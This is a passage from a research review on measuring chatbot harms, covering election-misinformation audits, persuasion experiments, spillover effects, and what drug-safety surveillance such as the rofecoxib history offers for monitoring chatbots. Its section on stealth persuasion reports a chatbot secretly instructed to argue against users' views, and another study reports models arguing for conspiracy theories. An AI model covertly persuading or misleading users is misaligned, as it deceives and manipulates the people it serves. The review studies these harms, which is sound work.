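Suppose a user asks when the election is, gets the wrong date and closes the app. The log records the false answer, but not whether the user believed it, checked it or had already voted. Researchers therefore have to ask users factual questions later. Effects on voting are harder to study. American states record who voted, and researchers could link those records to logs if users agreed. But the ballot is secret, so they have to ask people how they voted.

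A false belief is also different from a changed opinion. A chatbot can persuade someone to oppose a tax using only true statements, or teach them a false statistic that has no influence on their vote. Many of the largest experiments measure opinions, so they provide only indirect evidence about misinformation.

### What the person would otherwise have read

Suppose people ask a chatbot a million factual questions and 10% of its answers are false. If they believe half of the false answers, they come away with 50,000 false beliefs. Without the chatbot, though, they would have used a search engine, a newspaper or a friend. If 8% of those answers would have been false, and people would have believed half of them too, they would have acquired 40,000 false beliefs anyway. The chatbot therefore adds

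1,000,000 × (0.10 − 0.08) × 0.5 = 10,000

false beliefs, not 50,000. If the usual source were wrong 12% of the time, the same chatbot would prevent 10,000.

The answer also depends on how much people trust each source. If they believed 60% of the chatbot's false answers, perhaps because it sounds confident, but still half of the others, the chatbot would add 20,000 false beliefs. For people who would not have looked anything up, the baseline is the beliefs they already held, some of which the chatbot may correct.

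A false answer affects an election only through a chain of steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| People ask the model about politics | Logs and surveys |
| Its answers are false more often than the usual source's | Audits of chatbots, and a few trials that compare sources |
| People believe the false answers | Experiments, mostly with models told to persuade |
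| The belief lasts and changes a vote | Follow-up surveys for lasting beliefs, mostly assumption for votes |
| Users pass the belief on to others | Mostly assumption |

### How often the answers are wrong

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) audited six models by asking them about voting in ten American states and checking their answers. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, about 12% were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. Across all six models, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. The models did better on leading questions that contained a false or misleading claim, and none endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time in English.

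Other audits have produced very different figures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions. CyberScoop reports that by the 2026 follow-up tests in three states, the error rate of both had fallen to zero, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on whether an incomplete list counts as an error.

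The wording of the questions matters just as much. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. The best four answered over 90% correctly. When the questions contained a false premise, as they might if a user misremembered a story, models that had scored 88–96% scored only 19–70%. The error rate an audit finds can therefore be high or low depending on how many of its questions contain mistakes, and only logs can show how many of users' real questions do.

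An audit of chatbots also supplies only the 10% in the calculation above, not the 8%. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent or pending rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies. An old news article could easily mislead voters in those states too. A provider could measure both percentages by drawing a random sample of real questions from its logs, removing personal details, and putting the questions to both its model and a search engine. The people who check the answers shouldn't know which source each one came from.

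### Chatbots compared with search engines

A few trials have compared sources directly. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements before and after their research. Both groups got better at telling true statements from false ones, by almost the same amount.

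The trial is good evidence against a large difference, but it does not establish that the sources are equally good. On the scale of the team's statistical model, research improved people's judgement by 0.26, and the improvement was 0.02 larger with chatbots (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The team had planned in advance to treat differences below 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that in both directions. The benefit from chatbots could have been a third smaller than the benefit from search engines, or 50% larger. The trial also used models from 2024, and participants who had just been told to research a topic may have read more carefully than people do at home.

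*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) compared a chatbot with a traditional digital voter guide around California's November 2024 vote. People assigned to the chatbot became better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures. But this chatbot had access to the official voter guide, so the result shows what a chatbot can do with a reliable source and can't be assumed to hold for ordinary chatbots.

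The largest experiment on AI and news habits did not measure beliefs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed a trial in which *The Washington Post* randomly assigned 37,561 readers who searched its website to see either the usual results or an AI answer above them. Readers who got AI answers opened 6% more articles. Their consumption of widely read topics rose by 69%, but this figure counts an AI answer as consumed as soon as it appears on the screen. Among these readers, 35.1% opened an article on a widely read topic, compared with 36.9% of the others. If the newspaper had asked both groups a few factual questions a week later, it could have estimated the effect of AI answers on what readers believed.

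Observational studies of news habits haven't filled this gap. Like Padilla and colleagues' study, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that people search the web less after they start using ChatGPT regularly. But it warns that a change in what people need to know, such as when they start looking for a job, could affect both their ChatGPT use and their web searches. The records also don't show what anyone came to believe.

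### Can a conversation change what people believe?

Experiments leave little doubt that AI models can increase people's belief in misinformation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o was almost as effective at promoting the theories.

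Two further results suggest the harm is preventable. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief in the theories rose by just 4.6 points, while arguments against them stayed about as effective as before. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

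These experiments measure the effect of deliberate attempts to persuade, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually misleads by mistake. Their comparisons are also often artificial. To estimate the benefit of correcting false beliefs, for example, researchers may compare a conversation about a conspiracy theory with one about something irrelevant. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) did this after the shooting of Donald Trump in July 2024, with a control group that debated whether cats or dogs make better companions. It also included a group that received static information about the shooting, which is closer to what people would otherwise have read.

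*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest persuasion study, measured opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models. On average, a model that tried to persuade people moved their agreement with a political position by 9.4 points out of 100. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

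About 19% of the models' factual claims were mostly inaccurate, but this doesn't mean that the inaccurate claims made the models persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and telling them to do so also made them less accurate. One model that was told to invent information made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The study also did not measure whether people believed particular false claims.

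A changed opinion may also not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. But signing a petition during an online study takes much less effort than voting weeks later, so the effect on votes is still largely an assumption.

### How rarely persuasion happens in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers made sure the conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they don't. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people who used it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject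 fitted naturally into the conversation.

The secret instructions moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.00 to 0.07), while a single open argument with a chatbot, which the researchers gave to another group at the end, moved them by 0.36. Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts about economic news. Passing remarks also had little effect, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among people who heard the argument because of the secret instructions.

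Observational data are unlikely to reveal an effect this small, because people who discuss politics with a chatbot probably already differ from other users by far more than 0.034 standard deviations.

The dose in ordinary use is also small. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Many people could still be asking about these topics occasionally. Luettgau and colleagues estimate from a survey that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for political information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election.

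### Harm to people who never used the model

If a user repeats a chatbot's wrong election date to a friend, the friend may miss the vote without ever opening the chatbot. Because of this interference, a person has more than two potential outcomes. *Identification and estimation of treatment and interference effects in observational studies* (Forastiere, Airoldi and Mealli, 2016) describes outcomes that depend on a person's own exposure and on that of their contacts. We can write them as Y(a, g), where a is 1 if the person uses the chatbot and 0 if not, and g is the share of the person's contacts who use it. This notation assumes that only direct contacts matter, and that it makes no difference which of them use the chatbot.

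Suppose a false rumour about voting is circulating in a town of 10,000 people. If nobody used a chatbot, 10% would believe the rumour. But half the residents use one, and so do half of each person's contacts. The chatbot repeats the rumour, and 18% of users and 13% of non-users believe it.

| Effect | Comparison of averages | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of using the chatbot | Y(1, 0.5) − Y(0, 0.5) | 18 − 13 = 5 |
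| Spillover effect on non-users | Y(0, 0.5) − Y(0, 0) | 13 − 10 = 3 |
| Total effect on users | Y(1, 0.5) − Y(0, 0) | 18 − 10 = 8 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. An analyst who compares users with non-users in this town finds only the direct effect of 5 points, because the non-users have heard the rumour too. Across the 5,000 users, that is 250 extra believers, but the true number is 550, since 1,550 people believe the rumour instead of 1,000.

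The comparison can also get the direct effect wrong, because people who use chatbots tend to have friends who use them. Suppose that 80% of users' contacts use the chatbot but only 20% of non-users' contacts do, and that the spillover grows in proportion to g. Then 19.8% of users and 11.2% of non-users believe the rumour. The gap of 8.6 points overstates the direct effect, but multiplying it by 5,000 users gives 430 extra believers, which still understates the total. Forastiere and colleagues show how to adjust for contacts' exposure, but chatbot logs don't record who a user's friends are.

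#### Comparing whole communities

Vaccine researchers have long had to deal with spillover, because vaccinating some people can protect others. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) explains that they compare a population in which some people are vaccinated with one in which nobody is. Comparing unvaccinated people in the two populations gives the spillover effect, and comparing everyone gives the overall effect. In the rumour example, researchers would need a similar town without the chatbot. They would find that 15.5% of people believe the rumour in the town with the chatbot and 10% in the town without it, an overall effect of 5.5 percentage points. They would have to survey non-users as well, since a provider's logs don't include them.

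A trial can separate these effects by randomising twice. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that first randomly assigned each group of villages a share of households to receive a health programme, and then randomly chose the households. A provider could do the same with a new feature, offering it to none, a fifth or four-fifths of its users in different cities. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) notes that the direct effect can depend on how many other people are exposed, so it is useful to include several shares. For example, using the chatbot may add little in a city where everyone has already heard a rumour from friends.

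Without randomisation, researchers can compare regions that got a chatbot at different times, or compare changes in a region that banned it with changes elsewhere. These comparisons capture only part of the spillover, because rumours spread between regions. If people in the town without the chatbot hear the rumour from friends elsewhere, and 11% of them believe it instead of 10%, the estimated overall effect falls from 5.5 points to 4.5. Comparing one country before and after a launch avoids this problem, but an election campaign in the same months could bias the result.

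Comparing communities also requires many of them. Suppose the share of people who believe a rumour normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Researchers would need about ten towns with the chatbot and ten without it for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5.5 points. For an effect of 1 point, they would need about 250 towns in each group, and surveying more people in each town would not help.

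#### What users pass on

There is very little evidence about how far false beliefs from chatbots spread. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after talking to a chatbot. Arguments against a conspiracy theory made the posts considerably more accurate, while arguments for it had little effect. This suggests that corrections may spread more readily than falsehoods, but nobody read the posts, so we don't know whether they would have changed anyone's mind. Velez and colleagues couldn't measure spread to other people either, because their trial surveyed only people who used the chatbot.

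### Estimating the whole effect

No published study appears to have estimated the whole effect of chatbots on false beliefs or votes from observational data. Multiplying the separate findings together is unreliable. If 0.51% of a million American conversations concern elections, as in Claude's logs, and each contains one factual question, people ask 5,100 questions. If 12% of the answers are inaccurate or outdated, as in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, and people believe half of these, they acquire about 306 false beliefs. Assuming wrong answers from their usual sources would have been believed equally often, the chatbot adds about 100 false beliefs if those sources would have been wrong 8% of the time, but prevents about 80 if they would have been wrong 15% of the time.

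Researchers could avoid this multiplication by surveying beliefs in regions that receive a new model at different times. Surveying both users and non-users would measure the combined result of every step, including what people would otherwise have read and what they heard from friends. As with any staged rollout, randomizing the order of the regions would make the comparison much more convincing.

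## What can be taken from the monitoring of drugs after approval?

Most of the studies described so far began after somebody worried about a particular harm. Drug regulators also have to notice harms that nobody expected, in products that millions of people already take. They do this with reports from doctors and patients, and with routine analyses of health records. Both methods could be adapted to chatbots. But the history of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, shows that good evidence doesn't guarantee a quick response.

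### Five years of rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib was less likely to damage the stomach than older ones such as naproxen. In 2000, a large trial called VIGOR compared the two drugs. According to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. At first, the second explanation was generally accepted.

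Other data already made that explanation doubtful. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled the randomised trials. By the end of 2000, these included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk was 2.30 times as high with rofecoxib (95% interval 1.22 to 4.33). In observational studies, naproxen reduced the risk by only about 14%. If rofecoxib were harmless, a reduction of that size would make its users' risk about 1.2 times that of naproxen users (1/0.86), not five times. Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

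Rofecoxib's label gained a warning in April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. The deciding evidence came from APPROVe, which *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) describes as a placebo-controlled trial in 2,587 people with a history of bowel polyps. The trial had recorded 45 cardiovascular events with rofecoxib and 25 with the placebo. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that over 80 million people had taken the drug by the time of the withdrawal.

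#### The Kaiser Permanente study

David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) led the best-known observational study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). It used records from Kaiser Permanente, which provides health care to more than 6 million Californians, to identify 1.39 million people who had been prescribed rofecoxib or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. In a method called a nested case-control study, the team matched each of them with up to four people of the same age, sex and region who had not had such an event, then compared which drugs the two groups were taking on the date of the event.

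Rofecoxib users had 59% higher odds of serious heart disease (interval 10% to 132%) than people taking celecoxib, a similar drug that served as an active comparator. At high doses the odds were 3.58 times as high, but this estimate came from only 10 cases and 8 controls.

The records contained little about smoking and nothing about non-prescription aspirin, so the team telephoned a random sample of the controls. Among the 817 who took part, users of the different drugs reported similar smoking and aspirin use. Only 81 of them were taking rofecoxib, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Researchers could likewise survey a random sample of chatbot users to check for differences in loneliness.

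The paper also estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This estimate used risk ratios of 2 for standard doses and 5 for high doses, taken from two Merck trials. The Kaiser data gave ratios of 1.23 and 3.00 compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers. With those ratios, the estimate would still be about 31,000 to 50,000 cases.

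The study's data ended in December 2001, but the journal published the results in early 2005, after the withdrawal. By then, the information needed to detect the harm had been in Kaiser's computers for three years.

### What reports can and can't show

Regulators' oldest method is to collect reports of suspected side effects, called spontaneous reports, from doctors, patients and manufacturers. The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products, and in March 2026 it launched a single system to replace seven databases.

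To find patterns in so many reports, analysts often calculate a proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Reports of heart attacks | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | 30 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 300 | 50,000 |

Heart attacks make up 3% of the painkiller's reports and 0.6% of the others, so the ratio is

(30 / 1,000) / (300 / 50,000) = 5.

A ratio this high is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the painkiller makes heart attacks five times as likely. The calculation would be the same whether 10,000 or 10 million people took the drug. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If the painkiller causes a harmless rash that leads to another 2,000 reports, the ratio falls to about 1.7, although the number of heart attacks hasn't changed. The FDA warns users of its database that reports can't establish how often an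 event occurs or whether a product caused it.

Publicity can have the opposite effect. Suppose that after a lawsuit, 200 people report heart attacks they had years ago while taking the painkiller. The ratio then rises from 5 to (230 / 1,200) / 0.006 ≈ 32, even though no one else has had a heart attack.

Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*, found that after the VIGOR trial of rofecoxib was published, physicians' reports about the drug to the FDA stayed constant while lawyers' reports grew substantially. Patadia and colleagues studied the World Health Organization's separate database, which eventually received 2,422 reports linking rofecoxib to heart attacks. The number of reports crossed the threshold for a warning only in the last quarter of 2004, just after the drug had been withdrawn, although in 93% of them the heart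 attack had happened before the withdrawal.

The reports may have come somewhat earlier than this suggests. Maciejewski and colleagues found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the FDA's rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards. Patadia and colleagues searched for "acute" and "silent" myocardial infarction, but their search terms did not include "myocardial infarction" on its own, so they may have missed many early reports.

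Reports about chatbots would have the same weaknesses as reports about drugs. In about 5% of the FDA's drug reports, the supposed side effect is the condition the drug was meant to treat, such as diabetes in someone taking a diabetes drug. People who turn to a companion chatbot because they are lonely could easily report loneliness as one of its effects.

Comparing products by their number of reported cases is also misleading. Mills Rodrigo notes that ChatGPT accounts for most of the cases submitted to the Human Line Project. But ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, while estimates for Claude ranged from 18 to 30 million. If the two were equally dangerous and their users equally likely to report harm, ChatGPT would still have 30 to 50 times as many cases as Claude.

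### Searching health records

In active surveillance, regulators search health records for harms instead of waiting for someone to report them. The largest such system is Sentinel, which the FDA fully launched in February 2016. The Sentinel Initiative reported in October 2025 that the system was receiving new data on about 139 million people.

In Sentinel, insurers and health care organisations keep their own patient records instead of sending them to a central store, and convert them to a common format, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. When the FDA has a question, each organisation runs the same program on its own computers and returns only de-identified results, which a coordinating centre combines. For example, three insurers might each report how many of their members started a drug and how many of those had a stroke within 90 days. The centre can add up these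 numbers without seeing anyone's medical history. More than 120 of these drug studies have contributed to the FDA's decisions or discussions since 2016, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

Health records might have revealed the danger of rofecoxib much earlier. Patadia and colleagues reanalysed records covering 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, the rate of heart attacks was 4.5 times as high while people were taking rofecoxib as when they weren't. The team acknowledges that its method did not correct for confounding, and the ratio later settled at around 2. Delays in obtaining the data would have postponed the warning by six months to a year. Even so, a regulator could have known by 2001 that the possible risk needed urgent study.

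#### Testing again and again

A surveillance system checks for harm repeatedly as data arrive, which increases the risk of a false alarm. If analysts test 20 times at regular intervals and use the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

Sequential tests avoid this by setting a stricter threshold in advance. The original version, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, requires analysts to specify the size of the increase they are looking for. A later version called MaxSPRT uses whatever increase best fits the data. If analysts expect μ cases by a given date and observe c, where c is greater than μ, the test statistic is

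LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

Suppose a provider monitors crisis contacts among users of a new companion chatbot, with an alarm threshold of 3.7 for the test statistic. After ten weeks, the provider has observed 15 contacts, compared with 10 expected. The statistic is 1.1, so monitoring continues. After twenty weeks, it has observed 35, compared with 20 expected. The statistic is now 4.6, which triggers an alarm.

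The alarm is reliable only if the expected number is accurate. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of this approach in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US monitoring network. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although trials had led the researchers to expect the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A chatbot provider could make the same mistake if it compared this year's flagged conversations with last year's after improving its classifier.

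Sequential tests also usually assume that data won't change after testing. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". It can fail for chatbot logs when users delete conversations, so a provider should save the counts used in each test. The stricter threshold in sequential testing reduces false alarms due to chance but not those due to confounding, so the provider could combine sequential testing with empirical calibration.

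#### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series includes only people who had the outcome, and compares periods when each person was exposed with periods when the same person was not. Suppose 100 people each had one mental health crisis last year, and each used a companion chatbot heavily for a fifth of the year. If heavy use makes no difference, about 20 of the crises should have happened during it. If 30 did, the rate ratio is

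(30 / 0.2) / (70 / 0.8) ≈ 1.7.

The method cancels out anything about a person that stays constant and multiplies their risk, such as a family history of depression. This is very useful because logs contain so little about users. But the method does not remove the effects of things that change during the year, such as a divorce.

It also fails when early illness drives use. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and 20 crises happen during heavy use by chance. Another 15 people begin to feel worse, start talking to the chatbot late into the night, and are admitted to hospital two weeks later, so 35 crises occur during heavy use. If heavy use still takes up a fifth of everyone's year, the rate ratio is 2.2, so a chatbot with no effect appears to more than double the risk.

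A crisis can also change how much someone uses a chatbot afterwards. If people turn to it for comfort after leaving hospital, many crises will fall just before heavy use, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures* explains that the standard self-controlled case series method requires that later exposure does not depend on when the event happened. The length of follow-up must not depend on the event's timing either, which is a serious problem for studying suicide because death ends follow-up.

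Researchers can look for some of these problems by plotting events against time since exposure began. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found fewer hospital admissions than expected in the 28 days before vaccination, probably because people who had been ill postponed their appointments, and so analysed those days separately. However, *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* cites simulations in which excluding a short period before exposure may have overcorrected the bias. Treating that period separately also wouldn't help with the 15 people in the example, whose crises came after their heavy use began. For them, researchers would need evidence of when the illness started, such as weekly mood questionnaires.

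#### When a product is becoming popular

Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied a related method, the case-crossover design, to British health records. They compared each person's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same person's use in earlier three-month periods. This method would have detected a higher risk after rofecoxib had been on the market for two years, with a ratio of 3.94 (interval 1.88 to 8.25). A nested case-control study of the same records would have detected it after three years.

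However, the case-crossover estimate for the whole period was only 1.83. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use of a drug inflates such estimates, and use of a new drug usually rises quickly.

A chatbot's growing popularity can bias this comparison too. Suppose that among 1,000 people who had a crisis, 180 used a companion chatbot in the month before it but not in an earlier month, while 80 used it only in the earlier month. The ratio is 180/80 = 2.25. But if the chatbot was becoming more popular, people who had no crisis would show a similar ratio over the same months. Dividing the first ratio by the second corrects for the trend. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a Danish study that used this correction, called a case-time-control design, and found that it could have detected the danger of rofecoxib after a year and a half. Rising sales are therefore probably not the only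 reason self-comparison detects harms quickly.

### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot logs measure exposure better than prescription records do. Graham's team had to review prescription histories by hand because some patients were taking half a tablet and others two, a problem a chatbot provider wouldn't have.

Getting data on outcomes is a bigger obstacle. Each organisation in Sentinel holds both prescriptions and diagnoses for the same people, so it can answer the FDA's question without anyone else's data. With chatbots, the AI company holds the usage records and an insurer or hospital holds the diagnoses, so neither could answer such a question until someone had linked their records.

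Frequent updates also make harms harder to detect. Even the faster methods needed more than a year of data to detect rofecoxib's harm in Britain or Denmark. If a provider updated its model every month, two years of data would cover 24 versions. A surveillance system could still monitor the product as a whole, which would reveal harms common to many versions. To detect harms from individual versions, it would have to rely on outcomes that occur soon after use, or on large groups of users randomly assigned to the old and new models.

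Doctors usually record why they prescribe a drug, but there is no such record of why people choose a chatbot. Self-controlled methods, which compare the same person at different times, can't fully make up for this because the person's reasons may change from week to week. Drug surveillance also builds on trials that regulators require before approval. Most chatbots have no equivalent, so monitoring would have to look for common harms as well as rare ones.

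Finally, drug regulators have more power to require studies. Under a 2007 law, the FDA can require a company to study an approved drug's safety if reports and systems like Sentinel are insufficient. No regulator appears to have a comparable power to order a long-term study of general-purpose chatbot users. The US Federal Trade Commission came closest in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on young people, but it did not require them to conduct a new study.

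Legal powers alone wouldn't be enough. The FDA received the results of the VIGOR trial in 2000, but rofecoxib stayed on sale for four more years. Jüni and colleagues ask why neither the manufacturer nor regulators combined the evidence as it accumulated. A monitoring system for chatbots would need a rule, agreed in advance, about who must act on an alarm and how soon.

### Who could run such a system?

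#### Incident reports and state laws

AI incident databases are the closest existing equivalent of spontaneous reports, but they depend heavily on press coverage. A better reporting form would record which model the person used, when they started, how much they used it, what illnesses they already had and who filed the report. With the user's permission, the provider could then add the exact version and hours of use. Researchers still couldn't calculate a risk from such reports, but the reports would help them decide which harms to study.

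Some governments have begun to require reports from companies. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and, as Mills Rodrigo notes, requires reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Under the law as enacted, the first annual report is due in July 2027. Companies must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, lacks some of these reporting requirements. Mills Rodrigo reports that Washington and Oregon also passed chatbot laws in 2026 that require companies to disclose that replies are AI-generated and to follow stricter rules for users who may be minors.

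California's reports will be hard to interpret. If a company made 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, the increase could come from more users, more distress among them, or a more sensitive classifier. The state could make the numbers more useful by also asking for the number of users, the model versions and the classifier's error rates. Even then, the reports wouldn't show what happened to anyone after a referral.

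#### Access for outside researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain data that a company hasn't published. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study a systemic risk to the EU, such as serious harm to mental well-being. The detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025.

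A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it, or the service it belongs to, as a very large platform or search engine. Companies can also ask to change a data request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. Access to a provider's logs wouldn't give researchers diagnoses, so they would need a separate agreement with a health system.

Users can also download their chat history from many chatbots and donate it to researchers, along with answers to a questionnaire. Unlike one provider's logs, donations can cover several companies' chatbots. But researchers should invite people before knowing whether they have been harmed, for example through a general health survey, to avoid the selection bias in the Human Line Project's collection. Donated histories will also lack any conversations that users have deleted.

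#### Linking logs to health records

A more ambitious approach is to link chatbot logs to health records without giving either organisation the other's data. This could work in four steps:

1. When people sign up for a chatbot, the provider asks whether they will allow researchers to link their usage to their health records.
2. For those who agree, the provider and the health system each convert identifying details, such as name and date of birth, into a code, using the same secret key.
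3. An independent centre matches the codes. It receives dates, model versions and hours of use from the provider, and dates of diagnoses from the health system, but no names or conversations.
4. Approved researchers analyse the matched records on the centre's computers and take away only summary results.

The secret key stops anyone who lacks it from encoding a long list of names and birthdays and looking for matches. The centre must therefore not have the key. It should also withhold results for very small groups, since a single rare diagnosis on a known date could identify someone.

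The timing of consent can also bias the results. Suppose 100,000 people use a companion and 100,000 use an ordinary assistant, with 500 crises in each group. If the provider asks for permission to link data afterwards, half of the users in each group might agree, but 60% of companion users who had a crisis might do so because they want the company investigated. The linked data would then contain 300 crises among companion users and 250 among the others, giving a risk ratio of about 1.2 when the true ratio is 1. Asking at sign-up prevents this bias because nobody yet knows who will have a crisis, although the people who agree may still differ from those who refuse.

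Matching will also be imperfect, because many people sign up with a nickname or share an account, and some have several. Sentinel has a similar problem, with 541.5 million patient identifiers in its database, partly because people get a new one when they change health plans. Failed matches mainly reduce precision if they are equally common in both groups. But if companion users are more likely to hide their real names, more of their crises will be missing, and the companion will look safer than it is.

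### When the company controls the evidence

AI companies have the best data on their users and a financial interest in what those data show. Merck had the same conflict of interest with its drug rofecoxib. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes a Merck trial of the drug whose published results omitted some participants' deaths. The trial report's first author later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had written the first draft of the report. A later analysis by Joseph Ross and colleagues, covered by MDedge, concluded that the heart risks would have been apparent in 2001 if Merck had disclosed its unpublished trials. The researchers obtained the data only through lawsuits. Merck replied that their methods were flawed and their conclusions incorrect.

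The critics had conflicts of interest too. One member of Graham's team had advised both Pfizer, which sold the rival drug celecoxib, and lawyers suing over rofecoxib. Such ties are a reason to let other researchers check a result, though they don't make it wrong.

A more recent dispute concerns social media. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other companies. The filings say that Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to study the effects of deactivating Facebook, and that people who stopped using it for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. They allege that Meta then ended the project without publishing the results, and that some of its staff believed the findings were valid. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed.

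Meta's criticism of the study may be right. As in the trial in which people gave up AI assistants, participants may have reported feeling better because they expected to. But that trial's researchers published it, so others could examine its dropout rates and judge how much to trust it. Outsiders can't do the same for a study they have only read about in a lawsuit.

Selective publication can reverse the apparent effect of a product even if every published study is reported accurately. Suppose a chatbot increases loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, and the company runs many small trials, each with a standard error of 0.1. If the company publishes only the trials in which loneliness didn't rise, it will publish about one in six. The average estimate from those trials will be a reduction in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations.

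To prevent this, a provider and outside researchers could preregister each study and agree that the researchers will publish whatever they find. The provider could check the paper for personal information and add a reply, but not block it. Graham's study shows that organisations can give up this much control. Kaiser and the FDA both helped fund it, but their management had no role in its design, analysis or writing, and Graham had full access to the data. An AI company could accept the same terms, but some companies probably wouldn't unless a regulator required it.
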